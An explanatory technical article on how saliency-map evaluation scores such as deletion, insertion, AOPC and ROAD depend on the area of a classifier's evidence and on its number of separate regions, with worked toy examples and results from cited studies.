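# How saliency map evaluation scores depend on salient area and the number of salient regions

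## Saliency maps, and what "area" and "number of regions" mean

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, each scoring how much one pixel or patch of an image mattered to a model's output. If an image classifier (a model that sorts images into a fixed list of categories) labels a photograph "tiger", the map for that label might have high values over the animal's face and low values over the grass. Researchers usually display the grid as a heatmap over the image, and many papers call it an attribution map. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) defines saliency broadly, as the output of any function that scores the importance of each input feature to a model's output, so the term also covers maps over the words of a text. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) traces the idea in computer vision to work on gradients by Simonyan and colleagues, and lists later uses in reading chest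 X-rays and retinal photographs.

Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Researchers therefore score maps with metrics. Many of the scores depend on how much of the image a map highlights and in how many separate regions, as well as on whether it highlights the right parts.

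In research on human vision, "saliency map" instead means a prediction of where people will look. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analysed eight metrics for such predictions. Their benchmark had 300 natural images, with eye-tracking records from 39 observers who viewed each image freely for two seconds. Predictions can be compared with those records. Explanation maps cannot be checked in the same way, because there is no independent record of which pixels a network relied on. A map that closely matches human gaze may still misrepresent what a classifier used.

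### How the main methods produce a map

Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. A plain gradient misleads where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real image x:

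IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values over all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel identical to the baseline gets a value of zero, so a black baseline assigns zero to black pixels even when they are evidence for the prediction.

Class activation maps are coarser. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of a network, where each channel is a small spatial grid of activations. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, sums the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to image size, which gives a smooth map. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the grid is 7×7 for a standard-size image, so each cell corresponds to about 2% of the image.

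Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the output score backward through the network, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it. The shares in each layer add up to the score. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, a share can count for or against a decision, so anyone who turns an LRP map into a highlighted area must first decide how to treat negative values.

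Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another with a grey square and monitors the classifier's output. LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. On images, it first groups similar neighbouring pixels into superpixels and perturbs those (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, 2019), so its smallest unit is already a region.

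*RISE* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) applies many random masks to the image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's resulting score as the average prediction over the masks that leave that pixel visible. A pixel that the model ignores therefore also scores above zero, because the pixels that matter are visible in some of the same masks.

### Evidence and faithfulness

The evidence is the part of the image that the model's output depends on, whether or not a person would expect it. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) found that tampering with the spoon in an image labeled "chocolate sauce" lowered the class score more than tampering with the sauce-filled jar, which a person would probably expect to matter more. They suggest that the training images for that class contain more spoons than jars. In an image of a truck, another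 saliency method had highlighted the back bumper, but when they perturbed a box around the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper did not support the label.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with human annotation. They point out that a map can match an annotated object perfectly while the model relies on something outside that object.

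Researchers can't read the evidence directly from an image, so they alter the image to find it, and the result depends on how they alter it. Fong and Vedaldi's "deletion game" finds the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, while their "preservation game" finds the smallest region that keeps the score when the rest of the image is removed. These two regions can differ in area. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, because the network can react to the replacement itself. When one of their searches used a constant colour, it produced a mask that added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole in the picture untouched.

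### From a grid of numbers to a highlighted area

Every cell in a saliency map has a number, and a rule is needed to decide which cells count as highlighted. The highlighted area is the share of the image covered by those cells. A threshold rule keeps every cell above some value, such as a fixed number or the mean of the map plus one standard deviation. A top-k rule keeps the k highest cells, or the highest k per cent, which fixes the area in advance. An energy rule keeps the smallest set of cells whose values add up to a given share of the map's total, such as half.

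A region is a group of highlighted cells that are connected through highlighted neighbours and separate from all other highlighted cells. Graph theory calls this a connected component. *SSplain* (2025), a study of a classifier for an eye disease of premature infants, uses the size of the largest component to check whether the blood vessels in an explanation are connected. The number of regions depends on which cells count as neighbours. Ten cells along a diagonal form one region if touching corners are enough, but ten regions if cells must share an edge.

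A small invented map shows how much the choice of rule matters. The map has ten rows and ten columns. Four cells in a square at the upper left have the value 10, and a block of six cells further right in the same rows has the value 6. Three cells of value 4 connect the two patches, and the other 87 cells have the value 1. The total is 175, the mean 1.75 and the standard deviation about 2.11.

| Rule | Cells highlighted | Regions |
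|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the highest value | 4 | 1 |
| The ten highest cells | 10 | 2 |
| Above the midpoint between lowest and highest value (5.5) | 10 | 2 |
| Above the mean plus one standard deviation (3.86) | 13 | 1 |
| Smallest set that holds half the total | 13 | 1 |
| The same, after subtracting the lowest value from every cell | 5 | 2 |

The area ranges from 4 cells to 13, but the number of regions does not grow steadily with it. Lowering the threshold first adds a second patch, and lowering it a little further adds the cells that join the two patches. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) uses the midpoint as its threshold because that is closer to how heatmaps are usually displayed, while Boggust and colleagues threshold their gradient maps at one standard deviation above the mean. On this map, the two rules give different areas and different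 numbers of regions.

The last line of the table covers rescaling, which papers may mention only in passing. Different methods produce values in very different ranges, so researchers often rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which removes any uniform background. Rescaling does not change the results of the threshold rules and the top-k rule in the table, apart from the 80% cut, but it shrinks the energy set from 13 cells to 5. It most affects methods such as RISE, whose scores do not fall to zero outside the evidence.

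Stretching the values has a similar effect. Squaring every number in the invented map keeps the cells in the same order, but the midpoint rule then highlights four cells instead of ten. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) rescaled the values of a real map to show four maps with an identical ranking, some broad and some tightly focused. A top-k rule highlights the same area in all four.

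Such choices can change how methods rank. Fong and Vedaldi drew a box around the highlighted part of each map for about 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and counted an error when the box overlapped the annotated object too little. They tuned each rule separately for each method on held-out images. The best energy setting was 0.10 for plain gradients and 0.95 for the masks that their own method learns. With thresholds on the raw value, their masks had the lower error, 44.0% against 46.0% for gradients. With thresholds scaled by the mean of the map, gradients had the lower error, 41.7% against 43.2% for the masks. The differences are small, but they remain after tuning.

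The box can also hide the number of regions. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) runs a similar test on 2,000 ImageNet images and draws the box around only the largest connected region, which excludes any other regions from scoring.

### Four quantities, and the word "coverage"

Once a rule is in place, there are four quantities to distinguish. The highlighted area is the share of the image that the map highlights, and the evidence area, written a, is the share that the evidence occupies. The other two are the number of regions in the map and the number in the evidence. The map and the evidence can differ in area, number of regions, or both. For example, a map may highlight 30% of an image in a single patch when the model uses 10% of it in two places.

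"Coverage" can refer to different quantities. Boggust and colleagues use "ground truth coverage" for the share of an annotated object that the map highlights, and "saliency coverage" for the share of the highlighted cells that lie inside the object. Suppose an object of 10 cells sits inside a highlighted patch of 20 cells, in an image of 100. Ground truth coverage is then 100%, saliency coverage is 50%, and the highlighted area is 20%. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* treats a map with high ground truth coverage and low saliency coverage as overestimating the object. This interpretation applies to the model's evidence only if the model relies on the whole annotated object and nothing else, and the example of the spoon beside the chocolate sauce shows why that is unsafe to assume.

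Descriptions of how focused a map is can fail to separate area from number of regions in the same way. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, presents the ratio of a map's highest value to its mean as an indication of how restricted its active regions are. The ratio doesn't depend on where the cells lie, so scattering the invented map's 13 raised cells over the grid so that none touch would raise the number of regions to 13 without changing the ratio.

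### The metrics, and an image of 100 cells

Metrics for explanation maps fall into four families. Removal curves, such as the region perturbation of *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) and the deletion and insertion scores of *RISE*, remove or reveal cells in the order the map ranks them and track the model's output at each step. Single-mask scores apply the map to the image once, keeping or hiding the salient part, and compare the model's output with its output on the full image. Localisation scores compare the map with an object that a person has boxed or outlined. Concentration measures describe how concentrated the map's values are on a few cells, without running the model.

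The grid of 100 cells is small enough to work these scores out by hand. The evidence covers either 10 cells (a = 0.10) or 60 cells (a = 0.60), in one region or two. The small evidence is a block of two rows of five cells, or two strips of five cells far apart. The large evidence is a band of six full rows, or two bands of three full rows with four unused rows between them.

Suppose a rule highlights the ten highest-scoring cells. A map that ranks every evidence cell above every other cell then highlights all of the evidence when it is small, but only a sixth of it when it is large. A map that ranks the cells at random highlights, on average, one evidence cell when the evidence is small and six when it is large. Splitting the evidence into two regions doesn't change these figures, but it can change how the model responds when cells are removed. Each region may be enough for the prediction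 on its own, or the model may need both, and the outline of the evidence doesn't show which is true.

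## How the area of the evidence sets deletion and insertion scores

A deletion or insertion score is the area under a removal curve, which plots the model's output, usually the probability of the class it predicted for the original image. The score depends on how well the map ranks the cells and on how much of the image the evidence covers, so even a perfect ranking scores worse when the evidence is large.

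### The procedures

*RISE* sets out both tests as short algorithms. Deletion starts from the whole image and records the class probability. It then sets the N most salient pixels to zero, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking until every pixel is zero. If h₀, h₁, …, hₙ are the recorded probabilities, the trapezoid rule gives the deletion score:

D = (1/n) × Σᵢ ½(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ), for i from 1 to n

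Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order until the copy equals the original. The insertion score I is the area under the resulting curve.

The insertion test starts from a blurred image because an oval patch inserted on a plain canvas could lead a classifier to predict a balloon, and a blurred canvas produces fewer sharp edges. The deletion test uses a plain fill because a good classifier can often infer the detail of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. With these settings and ResNet-50, RISE's maps scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion over ImageNet photographs, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

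An older summary of the removal curve is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages the drop in the output s. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it, for L removal steps, as

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], for k from 0 to L

where xₖ is the image after k steps. Higher is better, since a good ranking makes the output fall early.

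ROAD, short for "remove and debias", changes both the order and the fill. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, remove pixels once with the most salient first and once with the least salient first. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. ROAD fills a removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds random noise with standard deviation 0.1, so that a model can't learn to recognise the filled pixels.

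They chose this fill because a constant colour leaves the outline of the removed area visible, and the outline can reveal the class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network on only the outlines of the removed areas, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The rankings of eight saliency methods under the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with the neighbour-based fill. They measured both correlations without retraining the classifier.

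Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, turn the two curves into one score per image:

ROAD = (1/|K|) × Σₖ [f(x without its k least salient) − f(x without its k most salient)]

Here k runs over the removal fractions K = {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8}. Removing the least salient 80% of an image's pixels leaves only the most salient 20%, which gives a point on an insertion curve. This version of ROAD is therefore an insertion curve minus a deletion curve, sampled at four points with a better fill for the removed pixels.

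### Only the ranking counts

These formulas use only the order in which a map ranks the cells, not the map's values. Gomez and colleagues used a softmax, which exaggerates differences but keeps the order, to make four maps from one map by Score-CAM, a class activation method. The four maps look different but rank the pixels identically, so they all get the same deletion score and the same insertion score. Domeniconi and colleagues show that ROAD also depends only on the order, and they combine it with terms that respond to the values in a composite score.

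Squaring the invented map's values cut the area that the midpoint rule highlights from ten cells to four, but would leave its deletion, insertion and ROAD scores unchanged. A map therefore can't score worse on these metrics just because it looks too broad.

### A model that responds to the share of evidence still visible

Deletion and insertion scores depend on the area of the evidence but not on the highlighted area. This dependence is easiest to derive for a model whose output equals the share of the evidence still visible.

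A perfect map ranks every evidence cell above every other cell. As deletion removes a fraction p of the image, the output is 1 − p/a until p reaches a, and 0 from then on. The area under this curve is a triangle with height 1 and base a:

D = a/2

During insertion, the output rises as p/a until all the evidence is restored, then stays at 1, so I = 1 − a/2. If cells are removed or inserted in random order, the first fraction p of them contains, on average, a fraction p of the evidence. Both curves are then straight lines, and both scores are 0.5 whatever the area.

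For this model, the deletion score on the 100-cell grid equals (r − ½)/100, where r is the average position of the evidence cells in the map's order. If ten evidence cells fill positions 1 to 10, r is 5.5 and the score is 0.05. If sixty fill positions 1 to 60, r is 30.5 and the score is 0.30. The cells of a large object can't have a low average position, because they take up too many places in the order.

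ROAD behaves similarly, but sampling only four removal fractions affects its score. When a = 0.6, removing the 20 most salient cells leaves 40 of the 60 evidence cells and gives an output of 0.67. Removing the 20 least salient cells leaves all the evidence and gives an output of 1, so the difference is 0.33. At the other three fractions the differences are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so a perfect map has a ROAD score of 0.5. When a = 0.1, every difference is 1, so the score is 1.

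| Score in this model | Perfect map, a = 0.1 | Perfect map, a = 0.6 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ROAD, four fractions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Deletion, first 30% of the curve only | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.255 |

The four-point ROAD score can't distinguish good maps from perfect ones when the evidence covers a small area. Any map that ranks all ten evidence cells in its top 20 scores 1.0. Ranking ten irrelevant cells ahead of the evidence triples the deletion score from 0.05 to 0.15 but leaves ROAD at 1.0.

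### Averages over images of mixed sizes

Benchmarks report the mean score over many images, so the result depends on how large the evidence is in those images. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of images with a = 0.1 and a = 0.6. A method that ranks the cells perfectly when a = 0.1 and at random when a = 0.6 gets a mean deletion score of (0.05 + 0.50)/2 = 0.275. A method that does the reverse gets (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40. Both methods rank perfectly on half of the images and at random on the other half, but the first gets a much lower, and therefore better, score.

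Maps of very different quality can also get the same score. A deletion score of 0.30 is the best possible at a = 0.6, but at a = 0.1 it is only 44% of the way from a random order's score to a perfect order's.

Rescaling each image between its random score and its best score removes the problem:

normalised deletion = (R − D)/(R − B)

where R is the average deletion score of random orders on that image and B is the lowest score that any order achieves. A perfect map then gets 1 and a random order gets 0 at every evidence area, and both methods in the mixed benchmark average 0.5.

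Subtracting the random score without dividing only partly corrects for area. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) subtracts the area under the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. In the model above, this gives a random order a score of 0, but a perfect map still gets 0.45 at a = 0.1 and 0.20 at a = 0.6. When cells interact, so that the effect of one depends on which others are visible, the average random order also need not follow the line. The paper proves that the insertion and deletion areas, measured against their lines and added together, average zero under random orders with or without interactions. This is because a random half of the image is the same kind of image whether the test reached it by adding or removing cells. The result holds only if both tests use the same fill, so it does not apply to *RISE*, which combines blur and zeros.

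The best score B is harder to compute than R. A grid of 100 cells has 100! possible orders, and sorting the cells by their individual effect gives the best one only for simple models. For text classifiers, *Normalized AOPC* (2024) estimates the lowest and highest attainable scores by beam search, which builds orders step by step and keeps only the most promising. It then rescales scores between these limits. In the toy model, this also makes the result independent of a and gives a random order a score of 0.5. On a set of short Yelp reviews, the limits differed clearly between models and varied from one input to the next. After rescaling, the ranking of models changed substantially, but the ranking of saliency methods on any one model stayed largely the same. This is somewhat reassuring for the common case of comparing several methods on one network and one set of images, but less so when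 one method does well on small objects and another on large ones.

A direct test would compare deletion or insertion scores between images with small and large objects or, better, between images with small and large areas of evidence. A search of preprints found no such study, though one may exist. The closest measurement comes from work on human gaze. *A study of parameters affecting visual saliency assessment* (2013) grouped images by whether their salient regions were small, medium or large. Scores were higher for small regions, and some models changed rank between the groups. Those scores compare gaze predictions with eye fixations and labelled regions, so they are weak evidence about deletion and insertion.

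*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran deletion and insertion on 100 images from each of three datasets. RISE's insertion score fell from 0.978 on handwritten digits (MNIST) to 0.61 on CIFAR and 0.50 on ImageNet, which the survey attributes to the growing number of pixels. Its deletion scores, in the same order, were 0.120, 0.124 and 0.044. Larger evidence would lower insertion scores and raise deletion scores, so evidence area can't be the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in their classifiers, backgrounds and number of classes.

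### Where real models depart from the toy

If a model's output is a sum of separate contributions from the cells, and both tests use the same fill, the deletion and insertion scores have the same total for every map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives scores for twelve methods on ResNet-50, with a black fill in both tests. The totals range from 0.49 for Sobol, which measures how much masking each patch makes the output vary, to 0.67 for RISE. The model's output is therefore not a simple sum of contributions from the visible cells.

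One common departure from the earlier model is saturation, where the output reaches its ceiling before all the evidence is visible. Suppose half of the evidence is enough for an output of 1, and below that the output falls in proportion. Deletion then has to remove half of the evidence before the output drops. A perfect map has a deletion score of 0.75a, which is 0.075 at a = 0.1 and 0.45 at a = 0.6. Its insertion score is 1 − a/4, or 0.975 and 0.85. Saturation also shifts the random score, to about 0.73 on both tests when the evidence has ten cells and 0.75 when it has sixty. A deletion score of 0.5 was no better than chance in the earlier model, but here it is close to the best possible at a = 0.6. R therefore has to be computed from random orders on the model itself.

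Another departure comes from the altered images, which are unlike those the model was trained on. Gomez and colleagues compared a bird-species ResNet-50's internal representations of masked and blurred photographs with those of 500 unaltered ones. Masking 40% of the image was enough to move the representations far from the unaltered group. Blurring also moved them away, but less far.

The area of the evidence, a, determines how much this drift affects the scores, because it determines where the curve changes. For a perfect map with a = 0.1, the deletion curve stops falling once 10% of the image is removed, while the picture is still mostly intact. With a = 0.6, the curve is still falling at 60%, well past the point where the representations had drifted. Insertion is instead a problem when the evidence is small, because with a = 0.1 the curve rises while at least 90% of the image is still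 blurred. A small region is also the easiest to reconstruct from its surroundings, so a blurred or neighbour-based fill may fail to remove it.

The choice of fill can change scores by more than the choice of saliency method does. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) used a blurred copy of the image as the fill for both tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It reports a deletion score of 0.31 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, while *RISE*, which set removed pixels to zero, reports 0.123. Both papers started insertion from a blurred image, and their insertion scores were close, at 0.65 and 0.677. Estimating the evidence area from the deletion scores with D = a/2 would give 62% of the image for *POLY-CAM* and 25% for *RISE*, even though the method and network are the same. The formula describes how scores change with area when everything else stays fixed, and it can't be used to estimate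 the area from a score.

### The resolution of the map

The method in *Making Sense of Dependence* divides the image into a grid of patches, masks patches at random, and scores each patch by the statistical dependence between masking it and the model's output. Novello and colleagues varied the grid for MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They averaged the results over 27 runs with different numbers of samples and sampling schemes.

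| Grid | One patch as a share of the image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 2.8% | 0.097 | 0.402 |
| 9×9 | 1.2% | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10×10 | 1.0% | 0.090 | 0.340 |

Finer grids improve deletion slightly (by 0.007) and worsen insertion much more (by 0.062). Novello and colleagues argue that deletion favours sharp maps, while a more spread-out map adds useful secondary information during insertion. Since neither test uses the map's values, "spread out" must refer to the order in which pixels are revealed. A coarse map reveals whole patches of neighbouring pixels together, whereas a fine map reveals smaller pieces from different places.

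The toy model explains only the deletion half of this result. Suppose a map has only four patches of 25 cells, and one patch contains all ten evidence cells. The map can rank that patch first but can't order the cells inside it, so its deletion score is 0.125 instead of 0.05. Coarseness raises the score much less when the evidence fills several patches. The same reasoning predicts that coarse maps also score worse on insertion, 0.875 against 0.95, but in the experiment they score better, so the toy model must lack something. Perhaps the network recognises a connected piece of an object more easily than the same number of pixels in scattered pieces, especially on a black background. A finer grid also has more patches to estimate from the same number of model runs, which makes the ranking noisier, although noise alone should hurt deletion as well.

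Gradient methods show a similar trade-off. Englebert and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. These methods produce maps with many scattered peaks. Removing those pixels disturbs the output quickly, but showing them alone isn't enough for the prediction. Englebert and colleagues therefore rank methods by insertion minus deletion, which rewards maps that do well on both. In the toy model, a perfect map scores 1 − a, so the combined score depends on the evidence area, as its two parts do.

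### Partial curves, and a study of breast MRI

Some evaluations keep only the start of the curve, on the grounds that the most salient cells matter most to someone looking at the map. This makes the scores depend more on area. Over the first 30% of the deletion curve, a perfect map beats a random order by 0.205 when a = 0.1 but by only 0.03 when a = 0.6, because half of the large evidence still remains at that point. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* also describes a variant for text that averages the drop after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words or word pieces. In the toy model, a perfect ranking scores 0.72 for the small evidence and 0.29 for the large, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

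Stopping the deletion curve early can also change which map scores better. For example, map A might rank eight of ten evidence cells 1 to 8 and the other two last, while map B ranks all ten 11 to 20. On the full curve, B has the better (lower) score, 0.15 against 0.23, because A leaves two evidence cells in place until the end. Over the first 30%, A has the better score, 0.092 against 0.15, because the area that its last two evidence cells would add after that point isn't counted.

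Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, report deletion and insertion curves for a classifier of breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, split by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model, a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices, had an accuracy of 0.57 and was best at distinguishing malignant scans (area under the ROC curve 0.81). They compared seven saliency methods, five of which use gradients and produce a different map for each class. They converted each map to patch scores, removed or restored patches in steps of 5%, averaged the areas under the curves within each class, and then averaged the three classes.

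They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white, or the lowest intensity in each scan, and the black and white values were far outside the range of the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer's computation, so it needs no fill. The table gives their results for the class-specific methods, and its last three columns all use attention masking.

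| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, lowest intensity | Deletion, white | Deletion, attention mask | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion | Insertion, first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.126 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.637 | 0.172 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.621 | 0.167 |
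| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.525 | 0.136 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.583 | 0.165 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 or 0.445 | 0.151 | 0.531 | 0.135 |

GMAR has two scores under attention masking because two tables in the study report different values. Its other version, which uses a different gradient norm, scored almost the same.

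Scores for random orders vary more across the columns than the best methods' scores do. Under the black fill, a random order scores 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test hardly separates a good map from a random order. Under attention masking, the gap is 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the small gap under the black fill to the unnatural images that fixed fills produce, and they chose attention masking for the rest of their tests. Attention masking also gave random orders nearly equal deletion and insertion scores (0.512 and 0.505), as the theory for a shared fill predicts.

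On the full deletion curve, Grad-CAM ties at 0.336 with Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients, although the study's text names Grad-CAM as the best. Over the first 30% of the curve, Rollout leads with 0.110 (95% interval 0.103–0.118) to Grad-CAM's 0.117 (0.108–0.127). These intervals overlap, so they don't establish a real difference. Both methods ran on the same scans, so a scan-by-scan comparison could still find one. Grad-CAM leads on insertion over both the full curve and the first 30%. The study describes Grad-CAM's map for a malignant scan as more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods, which fits the pattern from the grid experiment, though one scan is weak evidence.

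Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, to compare them fairly with attention methods that give one map for all classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Among these class-independent maps, Grad-SAM scored best on the full deletion curve (0.403 against 0.409 for Rollout). Rollout scored best over the first 30% (0.137 against 0.138), but a difference of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful.

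The study doesn't break its scores down by lesion size, and its average over classes combines scans whose evidence probably differs greatly in area. A malignant scan may contain one compact lesion, but a scan with no lesion has no such target. In the study's example of a scan with no lesion, the maps varied more between methods. If the model's "no lesion" prediction depends on tissue throughout the breast, even a perfect map would score poorly on deletion for that class, and a third of the final average would come from scans on which no method could do well.

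## What happens to these scores when the model uses several regions

Most of the formulas so far assume that the model's output grows with the share of the evidence still visible. A classifier may combine separate regions in a different way, and the same ranking of cells can get a deletion score close to 1 under one combination rule and close to 0 under another.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

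*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines three kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's top label when a fill value replaces every other pixel, where minimal means that no smaller subset does the same. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. These sets don't have to be connected, so a single sufficient explanation can consist of several regions.

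For the same classifier, the evidence area a can be small or large depending on how evidence is defined. Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels with ReX, a tool that estimates how much each pixel is causally responsible for the label. On average, about 4% of the image was sufficient, but a set that was both sufficient and necessary, and also reproduced the original confidence, required about 53%. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Reproducing the full confidence required 82% of the pixels.

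Kelly and Chockler filled the hidden pixels with zeros, but other fills lead to other definitions of sufficiency. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) defines a robust version, in which the hidden features may take any values within a set distance of the originals, and a probabilistic version, in which they are drawn from a chosen distribution. A patch that is sufficient when the hidden pixels are zero may not be sufficient under either of these definitions.

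Regions are redundant (a logical OR) if each is sufficient alone. Hiding one of two redundant regions doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary. Regions are jointly needed (a logical AND) if the model gives its output only when all of them are visible, so each is necessary but none is sufficient alone.

Regions can be redundant for one of a classifier's outputs and jointly necessary for another. If a model reports "lesion" when it detects at least one lesion, several lesions are redundant for that output, but its "no lesion" output depends on all the tissue together.

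Kelly and Chockler prove that if a classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never takes the label away, then every necessary set shares at least one pixel with every sufficient set. Otherwise, hiding the necessary set would leave a sufficient set fully visible, and the label would stay. Deletion therefore has to remove pixels from every sufficient set before the output changes, but it needs to remove only a few from each.

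Real classifiers follow this result only approximately, because they aren't monotonic. In one ladybug photograph, adding at most 20 pixels to a sufficient set changed ResNet-50's label to a young newt, although the model labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

### Two regions of five cells

Suppose the ten evidence cells in the 100-cell grid form two separate strips of five, and the model counts a strip only while all five of its cells are visible. In the redundant case, the model outputs 1 if at least one strip is fully visible and 0 otherwise. In the jointly needed case, it outputs 1 only if both strips are fully visible.

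If the output drops to 0 at the kth removal, the trapezoid rule gives a deletion score of (k − ½)/100. If it rises to 1 at the kth restored cell, the insertion score is (100 − k + ½)/100.

| Order of the cells | Redundant: deletion | Redundant: insertion | Jointly needed: deletion | Jointly needed: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strip first, the other last | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
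| Both strips first, one after the other | 0.055 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 0.905 |
| One strip first, all other cells at random | 0.205 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 0.155 |
| One cell of each strip first, their other eight cells last | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All cells at random | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the redundant case, insertion gives the same score to a map that highlights one strip and a map that highlights both, because the first complete strip already brings the output to 1. Deletion gives these two maps clearly different scores. In the jointly needed case, removing any evidence cell brings the output to 0, so every map that ranks an evidence cell first has a deletion score of 0.005, and only insertion shows whether the map highlights both strips.

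A map that finds one redundant strip and orders the other cells at random has a deletion score of 0.205, barely better than the 0.24 of a fully random order. Judged by deletion alone, the map would seem nearly worthless, even though the strip is enough for the prediction and the map's insertion score is close to the maximum.

A map can also get a good deletion score by ranking only fragments of the evidence highly. In the redundant case, the map that ranks one cell of each strip first and the other eight evidence cells last has the best deletion score, 0.015, because removing those two cells breaks both strips. This advantage is smaller when the model responds gradually. If the output equals the larger of the two strips' visible shares, removing cells alternately from the two strips gives 0.055, and removing one strip after the other gives 0.075.

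Something similar happens with real networks. I-GOS, a method developed at Oregon State University, searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the class score when it covers part of the image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group's review of its own work, reports that I-GOS tended to find masks that broke important features without covering them. These masks did well on deletion but poorly on insertion, and the problem was worse at high resolution. Its successor, iGOS++, also optimises the score when only the masked part is visible, which raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% on a 28×28 grid. The review attributes the earlier masks to adversarial effects, in which small unnatural changes mislead a network, so redundancy may not be the cause.

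Researchers disagree about which test matters more. Novello and colleagues favour deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image. According to the Oregon State review, insertion is much more important, because changing just a few pixels can produce an excellent deletion score. Both concerns are reasonable, but the table shows that either test alone misses one of the two situations.

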